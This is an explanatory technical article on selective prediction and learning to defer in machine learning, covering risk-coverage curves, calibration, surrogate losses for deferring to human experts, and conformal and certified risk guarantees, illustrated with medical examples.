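# Learning to Defer to a Trusted Expert: Selective Prediction and Its Limits in Safety-Critical Use

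## What it means for a model to abstain or defer

Selective prediction lets a machine-learning model give no answer on some inputs. In learning to defer, the system passes the cases it does not answer to another decision-maker, usually a person or a stronger model, and its training accounts for how well that decision-maker performs. Both methods suit settings where a wrong answer is far worse than a missing or late one, such as diagnosis, lending and driving. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) trace the option to refuse an answer to work by Chow in 1957. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) credit the original formulation of learning to defer to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues.

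A basic classifier for medical scans labels every scan it receives "tumour" or "no tumour". If it can abstain, it may return a scan without a label. If it can defer, it may send the scan to a radiologist, who then decides. Researchers call whoever receives the case the "expert", but the term describes a role, and the expert can be wrong, slow or unavailable.

### The parts of the system

Formally, a selective model is a pair of functions. The predictor *f* maps an input *x*, here a scan, to a label. The selection function *g* maps the same input to 1 or 0. When *g*(*x*) = 1, the system outputs *f*(*x*), and when *g*(*x*) = 0, it outputs "don't know". Papers on learning to defer call *g* the rejector and usually reverse the coding, so that 1 means handing the case to the expert. Because *g* uses only the input and the correct label isn't yet known, the system needs a proxy for the chance of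 an error.

Systems usually decide whether to abstain by using a confidence score. A neural network classifier typically produces one number per label, and a final step called softmax turns these into positive numbers that add up to one. The largest is the confidence score, and the system withholds the label if this score falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would report a "no tumour" label with confidence 0.97 but withhold a label with confidence 0.62. This method is crude, but Geifman and El-Yaniv count the score among the best available for an already trained network. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, warns that it is too high on ambiguous or unrecognisable inputs. Other scores measure how much several separately trained models agree, and SelectiveNet learns the selection function together with the predictor. Chow's rule sets the threshold by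 weighing the loss from an error against the loss from withholding an answer.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the model answers. Selective risk is the model's average error on the inputs it answers. In symbols, with a loss ℓ that is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one:

$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

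Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 10%. If it instead abstains on the 300 scans where its confidence is lowest, and those scans account for 80 of the 100 errors, its coverage is 70%. Of the 700 scans it still labels, 20 are wrong, so its selective risk is 20/700, or about 2.9%.

The predictor still makes the same 100 mistakes, so the whole gain comes from how well the confidence scores rank those mistakes below correct predictions. If the clinic had withheld 300 scans at random, it would have removed about 30 errors, leaving about 70 among the other 700 scans and a selective risk of 10% again. With a perfect ranking, withholding 100 scans would have removed every error.

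Varying the threshold across its range traces the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage. Withholding predictions at random gives a flat line at the overall error rate, which *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses as a baseline. The oracle curve is the best curve a given predictor allows. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026) obtains it by ranking cases by their actual errors, which no working system can know in advance.

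The area under the risk-coverage curve summarizes the curve in one number, and smaller is better. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) interpret this area as the expected selective risk when coverage is picked at random between 0 and 1. For a classifier with 10% error, random ranking gives an area of 0.10 and perfect ranking about 0.005. At very low coverage, the denominator is so small that a single confident mistake can dominate the result. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) therefore proposes dividing the number of errors among answered cases by the total number of cases. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 cases and gets 20 wrong, the result is 20 out of 1,000 instead of 20 out of 700.

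Error can fall sharply when a model answers fewer cases. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, Geifman and El-Yaniv measured an error of 6.79% when the network answered everything. A threshold on the softmax score reduced selective risk to 2.89% at 90% coverage and 0.42% at 70%. SelectiveNet reached 2.43% and 0.32%, so most of the improvement came from withholding answers and a smaller part from the special training. However, one threshold that they set on the training images to keep 75% of cases kept only 64% of new ones. To correct this, they choose the threshold on fresh images, which need no labels.

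### The cases left over

Selective risk leaves the 300 withheld scans out of account. The predictor could output anything at all on them, as Franc and colleagues point out, without changing the figure. But 300 patients are still waiting, and someone has to decide. Learning to defer therefore scores the whole system. Mou and colleagues write the loss on a single case as

$$(1-r(x))\,\mathbb{I}[h(x)\neq y] \;+\; r(x)\,\mathbb{I}[m\neq y]$$

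where *h*(*x*) is the classifier's label, *m* the expert's label, *y* the truth, and *r*(*x*) is 1 when the system defers. The symbol 𝕀 stands for 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Averaged over the 1,000 scans, the result depends heavily on who takes the 300:

| Who decides the 300 scans | Errors among the 300 | Errors among all 1,000 | Error of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
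| The model after all | 80 | 100 | 10% |
| A radiologist who is always right | 0 | 20 | 2% |
| A radiologist who errs on 5% of them | 15 | 35 | 3.5% |
| A radiologist who errs on 30% of them | 90 | 110 | 11% |

The break-even point is 80/300, or about 27%. A radiologist who errs more often than that on these scans makes the system worse than the model alone, even though the selective risk is still 2.9%. Scans that are hard for the model may be hard for people too, and people get tired. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly clears, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning.

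### Calibration

So far only the order of the confidence scores has mattered, but their values also matter when a doctor reads 0.9 as "90% likely to be right". A model is calibrated if, of all predictions given confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, give a clinical example in which about 70% of the patients assigned a 70% probability of a disease have it. The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. In practice, researchers estimate it by sorting predictions into bins, and the estimate varies with the choice of bins.

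A perfectly calibrated model can still give its correct and incorrect labels the same confidence. Suppose the scan classifier assigns a confidence of 0.9 to all 1,000 of its labels and is right on 900. It is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold would accept either every scan or none because they all have the same score. Choosing 300 scans at random would leave the expected selective risk at 10%.

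The constant forecast lacks what *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) calls sharpness: how much the true frequency of the outcome varies from one forecast value to another. The mean squared error of a probability forecast splits into three terms:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{variance of the outcome} - \text{sharpness} + \text{miscalibration}$$

If the outcome is whether the label is right, its variance in the example is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated but has no sharpness, so its error equals this variance. A calibrated forecast that separated reliable labels from doubtful ones would have a lower error.

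The opposite, good ranking with poorer calibration, also occurs. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, compared a single network with the average of two networks on 917 images of cells from cervical smears. The difference in accuracy, 96.6% for the single network and 97.3% for the average, was not statistically significant, but averaging halved the area under the risk-coverage curve, from 0.0045 to 0.0022. The averaged model could answer 72.8% of the cases before its first error, compared with 18.3% for the single network. But its calibration error was higher, at 0.034 against 0.025. Albzour and Lam explain that averaging pulls scores towards the middle of the range, which makes them worse as probabilities but also lowers the scores of either network's confident mistakes.

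The dataset is small, and the researchers warn against treating 72.8% as a clinically tested operating point. The averaged model also missed 14 abnormal cells when it had to answer every case, compared with 10 for the single network. The area under the curve weights missed abnormalities and false alarms equally, so it does not reflect the difference. Rescaling the scores after training can often fix calibration, but Rabanser shows that it cannot fix a bad ranking if it keeps the scores in the same order.

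### Promises about many cases and about one

Calibration lets a clinic predict how many of its labels will be right, but not which ones. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) describes this limit for probability forecasts in general. The same distinction separates two kinds of formal guarantee. A marginal guarantee holds on average over a population of cases, such as all the scans a hospital will send next year. A per-instance guarantee, which is much harder to obtain, holds for each case, including the scan now on the screen.

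*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) describes an imagined skin clinic whose software lists possible diagnoses for each patient and guarantees that the list contains the right one 90% of the time. The software can meet this guarantee overall even if the list contains the right diagnosis for 92% of white patients, who make up 95% of the clinic's patients, but only 62% of Black patients, who make up the other 5%.

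### From one scan to months of treatment

In a course of treatment, each decision changes the patient's condition before the next one, whereas a wrong label on one scan does not change the next patient's scan. Describing treatment decisions therefore takes a few terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions in sequence.

Suppose a patient with a chronic illness comes in once a month for six months. The state is the information about the patient's situation at a visit. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025), a paper on learning treatment rules from clinical records, builds the state from current measurements, the last treatment and its result, and a simple summary of earlier history. The action is the choice made at that visit, such as continuing a pill or switching to injections. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state,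 possibly with some randomness. The trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the first visit to the last.

*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) uses a similar choice between a pill and a shot and treats deferral as one more action. When the system defers, the clinician's policy decides for that step.

Value requires one further ingredient, the reward *R*, a number for how well the patient does after each action. The value of a state *s* at visit *t* under a policy π is the expected sum of rewards from there to the last visit *T*, if the policy makes all the remaining choices:

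$$V_{\pi,t}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=t}^{T} R_j \,\Big|\, S_t = s,\ \pi\Big]$$

Suppose the pill earns a reward of 8 in the first month but only 3 in each of the next five, because its effect wears off. Injections earn 5 in the first month and 7 in each of the next five. The pill is better in the first month, but over all six months it earns 23 and injections earn 40. Starting with the pill and switching to injections at the second visit would earn 43 if the injections still worked as well by then, but 28 if the delay had reduced their reward to 4 a month. The value of today's action therefore depends on who or what chooses afterwards, including any later deferral, and on how the illness responds.

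Value is an expectation because that response is uncertain. *Computational medication regimen for Parkinson’s disease using reinforcement learning* estimates the probabilities by counting how often patients in a given disease state, on a given medication, had moved to each of the other states by the next visit.

Joshi and colleagues object that earlier deferral methods treat each visit separately and base the decision to defer on the immediate prediction. For any system that may abstain or defer, we should therefore ask what its designers promise about the current case and about the steps that follow.

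## When handing over a decision is the right choice

For a case considered on its own, the right choice is the one with the lower expected loss. Chow worked this out in papers from 1957 and 1970 for a system that can answer or abstain, and the rule for deferring to an expert extends that result.

### A fixed cost of abstaining

Suppose that a wrong label costs 1, a right label costs nothing, and abstaining costs *c*, a number between 0 and 1. Let η<sub>y</sub>(*x*) be the probability that *y* is the correct label for the input *x*. A system that answers should pick the most probable label. Its expected cost is then the probability that this label is wrong, while abstaining costs *c* whatever the truth is. Answering is at least as good as abstaining when

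$$1-\max_y \eta_y(x)\le c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \max_y\eta_y(x)\ge 1-c$$

Under Chow's rule, if the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the system should answer only when its top label has a probability of at least 0.9. With two labels, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the system should always answer if the penalty for abstaining is at least half the penalty for an error.

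The rule requires true probabilities, but a trained model provides only estimates. Suppose *c* = 0.1 and a model reports a confidence of 0.95 on scans it labels correctly 80% of the time. The model will answer because 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.9, but its expected loss is 0.2, compared with 0.1 for abstaining.

A second difficulty is that this framework assumes a constant penalty *c*, as Mozannar and Sontag (2020) point out in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. In a clinic, handing over a scan would carry the same penalty whether the radiologist reads it easily or gets it wrong.

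### An expert who can be wrong

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017; published at a conference in 2018) starts from the objection that whoever decides after the model passes does better on some inputs than on others. It gives the hypothetical example of a model that detects skin cancer but does badly on melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should keep them despite its uncertainty.

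The deferral loss introduced earlier already replaces the fixed cost with the expert's own errors. With an added query cost β, the price of consulting the expert, its average over all cases is

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbb{I}[h(x)\neq y]+r(x)\big(\mathbb{I}[m\neq y]+\beta\big)\Big]$$

A query cost of 0.02 means that the clinic would accept one extra error to save fifty consultations.

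Let *a*(*x*) be the probability that the expert is right on an input that looks like *x*. Keeping the case costs 1 − max<sub>y</sub> η<sub>y</sub>(*x*) on average, and deferring costs 1 − *a*(*x*) + β. The choice on one input does not affect the cost of any other, so the best rejector simply takes the cheaper option each time. It defers when

$$a(x)-\beta>\max_y\eta_y(x)$$

Mozannar and Sontag prove this for a query cost of zero and note that an added cost fits the same analysis. Here are two cases with a query cost of 0.02:

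| | Model's chance of being right | Expert's chance of being right | Cost of keeping | Cost of deferring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.47 | Keep |
| Case B | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Defer |

A system that defers whenever its confidence is below 0.8 makes the wrong choice in both cases, deferring on case A and deciding case B itself. If half of all cases are like A and half like B, its average loss is 0.285, which is worse than never deferring (0.25) or always deferring (0.26). The optimal rule has an average loss of 0.225. No confidence threshold can match it, because any threshold high enough to defer on case B also defers on case A.

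Low confidence alone is therefore a good reason to defer only when the expert is about equally accurate on every input, because *a*(*x*) is then constant and the optimal rule reduces to Chow's. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) likewise explains that Chow's fixed cost amounts to assuming an expert whose accuracy is known in advance.

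The expert may also have information that the model lacks, such as the patient's records. The rejector decides without this information, so *a*(*x*) is an average over all the patients whose scans look like *x* to the model. The rule also assumes that the expert's accuracy and the query cost are fixed. This assumption fails for experts whose accuracy changes, a case Mou and colleagues study, and for experts with a queue of waiting cases.

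### A loss that a network can learn from

Nobody knows η<sub>y</sub>(*x*) or *a*(*x*). Designers have records, each with an input, the correct label and what the expert said. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, can't directly find the classifier and rejector with the lowest system loss on those records, because it follows the slope of the loss and this loss counts errors. A small change to a network's parameters usually changes no decision, so the count stays flat and then jumps. Where the count is flat, its slope is zero and doesn't show which way to change the parameters.

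Other ways of searching for a good classifier and rejector also have limits. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied a simple case with two labels, in which the classifier and the rejector each divide the inputs with a single flat boundary. They proved that even when some such pair makes no errors, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which few theorists expect. Without deferral, an error-free linear classifier is easy to find if one exists. Their exact method, which uses integer programming, handles only datasets of moderate size.

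Researchers therefore train on a surrogate, a smooth loss that stands in for the true one. Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more label. For *K* labels, the network produces *K* + 1 scores, and softmax turns them into positive outputs *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>K</sub> for the labels and *q* for deferral, which together add up to one. The loss on a single record is

$$-\log p_y \;-\; \mathbb{I}[m=y]\,\log q$$

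The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it shrinks as *p<sub>y</sub>*, the output for the correct label, grows. The second term shrinks as *q* grows, but it counts only if the expert was right on this record. Suppose *p<sub>y</sub>* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.3. If the expert was right, the loss is 0.69 + 1.20 = 1.89. If the expert was wrong, the loss is 0.69, and training raises only the correct label's output. After training, the system defers when *q* is at least as large as every label's output.

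To see why this leads to the right decisions, average the loss over all records with the same *x*:

$$-\sum_{y}\eta_y(x)\log p_y \;-\; a(x)\log q$$

The weights in front of the logarithms add up to 1 + *a*(*x*). Such a sum is smallest when each output is proportional to its weight, which gives

$$p_y=\frac{\eta_y(x)}{1+a(x)},\qquad q=\frac{a(x)}{1+a(x)}$$

*q* and each *p<sub>y</sub>* have the same denominator, so *q* exceeds the largest *p<sub>y</sub>* exactly when *a*(*x*) exceeds the largest η<sub>y</sub>(*x*). The network therefore makes the same choice as the optimal rejector does when there is no query cost.

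### What consistency leaves open

A surrogate is called consistent if minimising it also minimises the true loss. The argument above assumes that the average over the population is known exactly, which would take unlimited data, and that the outputs at one *x* can take any values, independently of the outputs elsewhere. Real networks and linear models cannot represent every function, so for them minimising a consistent surrogate is not guaranteed to minimise the true loss.

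Mozannar and colleagues showed that this gap matters. They generated data with 30 features for which an error-free linear classifier and rejector existed. The softmax surrogate and the other earlier methods they tried did not get close to zero error, however much data they received within the range tested. The cause lies in the first term of the softmax loss, which penalises the classifier for missing the correct label even on inputs that the expert is going to handle. They proposed instead

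$$-2\log\big(p_y+\mathbb{I}[m=y]\,q\big)$$

For a record on which the expert was right, with *p<sub>y</sub>* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.9, the system rightly defers and the new loss is zero. The softmax loss is 2.41, nearly all of it from the label that the classifier no longer needs to get right. The new loss is realizable-consistent, meaning that if the available models include an error-free pair of classifier and deferral rule, minimising the loss finds one. Models trained with it came close to zero error on the synthetic data.

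Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* that the loss of Mozannar and colleagues is consistent in both senses, which settled the open question of whether any single loss could be. They also extended the theory to general deferral costs, such as the expert's error plus a fee. For some of their losses, they proved a third guarantee, a bound on the excess system error within a given class of models that applies before training has reached the minimum.

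Realizable consistency is a limited guarantee because it applies only when a classifier and radiologist can together read every scan correctly, and some scans are too ambiguous for that. In another of Mozannar and colleagues' synthetic tests, with 1,000 records and no error-free solution, the best possible pair had an error of 7.5%. Integer programming reached 11.2%, the new loss 17.8% and the softmax surrogate 21.4%. The new loss is also not convex, so training can stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest. Given the hardness result, no convex loss could have the same guarantee for linear models.

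### Estimates of accuracy above 100%

The doctor who receives a case, or the manager who sets the query cost, may want to know how likely the expert is to be right. In principle the softmax surrogate supplies this number. At the optimum *q* = *a*/(1 + *a*), and solving for *a* gives

$$a=\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Since the expert's accuracy *a* is a probability, *q* should never be more than one half. But softmax can produce any value between 0 and 1, and nothing else in the network limits *q*. If *q* is 0.6, the estimated accuracy is 0.6/0.4, or 150%.

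Verma and Nalisnick (2022) discovered this problem in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* and illustrated it with an infallible expert and a classifier that can only guess between two labels. The ideal outputs are 0.25 for each label and 0.5 for deferral, although one would expect nearly all the weight to go to deferral. They then trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five of the ten categories and 20% of the time on the rest. The network's estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 100% on 39.4% of the test images. Rounding those values down to 100% left a calibration error of 7.58%.

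The system can still make the right decision despite such an error. With *q* = 0.6, no label's output can exceed 0.4, so the system defers, as it probably should. But the estimate is useless for telling anyone how far to trust the expert or for subtracting a query cost chosen after training.

Verma and Nalisnick's remedy is to train *K* + 1 separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each label and one for the question of whether the expert is right. Each has its own output *s* between 0 and 1, and the outputs need not add up to one. On a single record, the one-vs-all loss is

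$$-\log s_y-\sum_{y'\neq y}\log(1-s_{y'})-\mathbb{I}[m=y]\log s_\perp-\mathbb{I}[m\neq y]\log(1-s_\perp)$$

The first two terms raise the output for the correct label and lower the others. The last two do the same for *s*<sub>⊥</sub>, the output for the expert: it goes up when the expert was right and down when the expert was wrong. The softmax loss has no term for the expert's mistakes. Averaged over records with the same *x*, the last two terms become

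$$-a(x)\log s_\perp-(1-a(x))\log(1-s_\perp)$$

which is smallest at *s*<sub>⊥</sub> = *a*(*x*). The network estimates the expert's accuracy directly, and the estimate can't exceed 100%. In the CIFAR-10 test the calibration error fell to 3.01%, and across Verma and Nalisnick's experiments the system was about as accurate as with softmax or better. The price is that the label outputs no longer form a proper set of probabilities.

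Cao and colleagues later showed that the problem arises whenever a loss treats deferral as just another label, and that softmax itself is not the cause. The class probabilities must add up to one, but the expert's accuracy does not belong in that sum. Their method keeps softmax for the labels and estimates the expert's accuracy with a separate function, which makes both sets of estimates valid.

### Training together or in turn

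The surrogates described so far train the classifier and rejector together. The older, simpler approach first trains the classifier for ordinary accuracy, then holds it fixed and trains a rejector to choose between it and the expert. With unlimited data and unrestricted models, this also gives the optimal rule, because the best label for an input doesn't depend on who else might decide.

Training a classifier without accounting for the expert can fail when the available models are limited. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with two groups. The expert is perfect on the larger group, whose labels no linear classifier can separate, while the smaller group is easy for a linear classifier. A linear classifier trained alone on both groups does well on neither, but one trained to account for the expert can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one. In 200 random simulations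 of this kind, joint training raised system accuracy by an average of 6.39 percentage points over training separate models for the classifier and the expert.

That gain came from a modified loss that ignores the correct label whenever the expert is right, and this version is not consistent. The consistent softmax loss only matched the separately trained models. In this experiment, the theoretical guarantee of consistency helped less than letting a weak classifier specialise.

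Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, worked out how much two-stage training can lose. They measure the flexibility of a class of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. With *d<sub>h</sub>* for the classifier and *d<sub>r</sub>* for the rejector, the largest gap in error that unfavourable data and experts can produce, for the best-chosen model classes of that flexibility, satisfies

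$$\frac{1}{d_h+1}\;\le\;\text{gap}\;\le\;\frac{d_r}{d_h}$$

A linear classifier on ten features has a VC dimension of 11, so two-stage training can lose at least 8.3 percentage points. For a classifier with dimension 1,000 and a rejector with dimension 10, the gap is between 0.1 and 1 point. The result holds for problems with two labels if both approaches find their best solution.

The choice between joint and two-stage training may depend on the available data. A hospital may have a million scans with confirmed diagnoses but only a few thousand that a particular radiologist has read. Joint training needs the radiologist's answer on every scan it uses, whereas the first stage of two-stage training can use all million. Charusaie and colleagues prove that this extra data can give two-stage training the better error bound if the models include the best possible classifier. As a compromise, Mozannar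 and Sontag trained a small model to predict where the expert errs, used it to fill in the missing records, and then trained jointly. With an expert simulated from real people's labels of CIFAR-10 images, the system was 96.29% accurate, against 95.09% for separate training.

Mozannar and colleagues warn that a jointly trained classifier may be very poor at the cases it has learned to leave to the expert. This weakness doesn't show up in the system's overall accuracy. If the radiologist is away for a day, the clinic can't safely let the model read every scan. Mozannar and colleagues suggest adding a term to the loss that trains the classifier on every case, but the method then loses its realizable-consistency guarantee.

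### Several experts, and what to tell them

With several experts, the optimal rule compares the model on each input with the expert that is best after subtracting query costs. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) constructs realizable-consistent losses for joint training with several experts, but its proof covers the logarithmic loss that most networks use only when there is a single expert. For two-stage training, *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) proves both kinds of consistency for logistic-type losses. Mao and colleagues note that an earlier two-stage method had realizable consistency only when each expert's cost was constant, and they give losses that keep it when the cost is the expert's error.

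A model can still train poorly with a consistent loss. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) examined how adding experts affects the softmax surrogate. Each expert who was right adds a term to the loss, so if eight were right, only one of nine terms concerns the correct label. The ideal outputs also shrink. If the model's top label has a probability of 0.90 and one expert is right with probability 0.95, the outputs are 0.46 for the label and 0.49 for the expert. With eight identical experts, they are 0.105 for the label and 0.110 for each expert. The order is still right, but a small estimation error can reverse it.

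To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose skills largely overlapped, so that extra experts added little. The accuracy of the whole system was:

| Training loss | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with deferral as extra labels | 81.5% | 79.0% | 71.2% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 82.7% | 78.3% |
| One-vs-all | 90.1% | 89.0% | 88.0% |
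| Classifier alone, no deferral | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| Decoupled loss | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% |

The first three losses are consistent, but all of them produced systems that did worse than never deferring. Montreuil and colleagues' own decoupled loss uses softmax for the labels and a separate yes-or-no output for each expert. It averages the experts' terms so that a large number of experts doesn't outweigh the classifier.

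The artificial experts account for much of the difference. When the same researchers used real people's answers and trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, the decoupled loss reached 96.2% accuracy and the three others reached between 95.3% and 96.0%, all far above the classifier alone, at 89%. They also found that, on a dataset of clothing pictures, one-stage and two-stage training differed in accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points when the labels and the experts had separate networks. Letting the two parts share a network added a few tenths of a point.

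A system can also choose what information an expert receives. For example, a fraud detector might pay for more details of a transaction before a second model assesses it. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) shows that under the optimal rule, the system first finds which extra information, if any, gives each expert the lowest sum of expected error and fees. It then picks the expert with the lowest total.

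Multiplying one training loss for the choice of expert by another for the choice of advice can make the system pick the wrong expert. In one example, the first expert has a loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second has a loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. With exponential training losses, however, the 0.90 counts against the first expert even though the system would never use that option. Training compares 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60 for the first expert with 2√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.40 for the second, and selects the second because its value is lower.

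One alternative to treating every pairing of expert and advice as an extra label is to estimate each pairing's expected error and add the known fees. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, this reduced the average cost per case from 0.584 to 0.576 at one level of fees. On fraud data, it reduced the cost from 0.258 to 0.253. These gains are small, and the researchers measured them on the same development data they used to choose settings.

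## What the guarantees promise about a single case

A trained system has to apply the optimal rules to estimated probabilities, so a hospital may want a guarantee that holds even if the estimates are poor. Several methods offer one, usually by checking the system on a sample of cases with confirmed answers. The meaning of such a guarantee for an individual patient depends on what it averages over.

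### A bound on selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, start with a trained classifier and a confidence score. The user chooses a target *r* for the selective risk and a small probability of failure δ. Their algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, then looks for the lowest confidence threshold that it can certify:

1. Take *m* labelled cases that played no part in training and sort them by confidence.
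2. Put the threshold in the middle of the list, and count the cases above it and the classifier's errors among them.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate above the threshold. If the bound is below *r*, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise raise it.
4. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time. With 5,000 cases this takes 13 rounds.

The bound in step 3 allows for luck. If the classifier made *e* errors on *n* accepted cases, its true error rate may be higher than *e*/*n*. The algorithm finds the error rate *b* at which so few errors would be very unlikely:

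$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{k}$$

The left side is the chance of seeing *e* errors or fewer if the true rate is *b*. On the right side, *k* is the number of rounds. Each round has its own chance of a misleading sample, and dividing δ by *k* keeps the total at or below δ. With no errors, the equation becomes (1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup> = δ/*k*. For δ = 0.001 and 13 rounds, the classifier must classify 943 accepted cases without an error before the bound drops below 1%.

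Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to choose thresholds and another 5,000 to test them, with δ = 0.001. The network's error on all images was about 6.5%.

| Target for selective risk | Selective risk on test images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the guarantee was that the right label would be among the network's top five guesses for 98% of accepted images, at a coverage of almost 60%.

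The guarantee requires that future cases come from the same population as the labelled sample. It holds even if the confidence score is poor, but a poor score reduces coverage or leaves the certified bound far from the target.

Selective risk is an average over the accepted cases, while the probability 1 − δ concerns the draw of the labelled sample. If many hospitals each ran the procedure on their own sample, fewer than one in a thousand would end up with a selective risk above the bound. Neither the selective risk nor 1 − δ is the probability that a particular patient's label is right.

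### What the average can hide

Suppose a clinic has a certified selective risk of 2%, and its system accepts 10,000 patients who fall into two groups:

| Group | Accepted patients | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 9,500 | 1% | 95 |
| Small group | 500 | 21% | 105 |
| All | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |

The guarantee holds, although a patient in the small group faces an error rate more than ten times the certified rate. Withholding answers for the small group would halve the selective risk and remove only 5% of the answers. A confidence threshold will withhold those answers only if the model's scores are lower for these patients, and a model that has seen few of them in training may be just as confident about them as about others. These numbers are invented, but experiments on selective classifiers have measured gaps of this kind.

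If the clinic knows who belongs to the small group, it can certify that group separately, but this takes a lot of data. A sample of 1,000 accepted patients would include about 50 from the small group, and even if the model labelled all 50 correctly, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be 5.8%. Bringing the bound below 2% would take at least 149 patients from the group, all labelled correctly, and so a sample of about 3,000. The clinic also has to think of the group first, and its records may have no label for patients with a rare combination of conditions.

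### Sets that contain the answer

The imagined skin clinic uses conformal prediction to produce its lists of diagnoses, which carry a 90% guarantee. For a numerical outcome, the method gives a range instead of a list. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a doctor who wants to tell a patient how much a drug will lower their blood pressure.

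The most common version, split conformal prediction, divides the past records into two parts. The doctor fits any model to one part and uses it to predict the outcomes in the other. Suppose the second part contains 99 patients. The doctor sorts the 99 prediction errors by size, from smallest to largest, and for a 95% guarantee takes the 95th, because 0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95. If that error is 6 mmHg and the model predicts a drop of 12 mmHg for the new patient, the doctor gives a range of 6 to 18 mmHg.

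This works because of symmetry. If the new patient resembles the 99 others in the sense that any ordering of the 100 is equally likely, which statisticians call exchangeability, the new prediction error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the list. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th of the 99 recorded errors. In symbols, with *C*(*X*) for the range and α = 0.05,

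$$\Pr\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

The argument does not depend on the model's quality. A bad model makes large errors, which lead to wide ranges. With fewer than 19 held-out patients, the 95% range is infinite. The argument does require exchangeability, which fails when one decision changes the next case, and conformal methods for whole trajectories need other arguments.

The literature calls this property marginal coverage, where "coverage" means how often the range contains the true value, not how often the system answers. The 95% is an average over both new patients and possible draws of the held-out records. A hospital has only one set of records, and if those patients were easy to predict, its ranges will be too narrow. With 99 held-out patients, a single hospital's long-run coverage typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points.

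For diagnoses, the set is a list of labels, and a system can use the list's length to decide when to answer. The framework in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) accepts the model's label if it is the only one on the list. Otherwise it passes the case to an expert, chosen from a pool based on each expert's past mistakes. This avoids training a rejector, but the 95% guarantee does not apply to the accepted cases alone.

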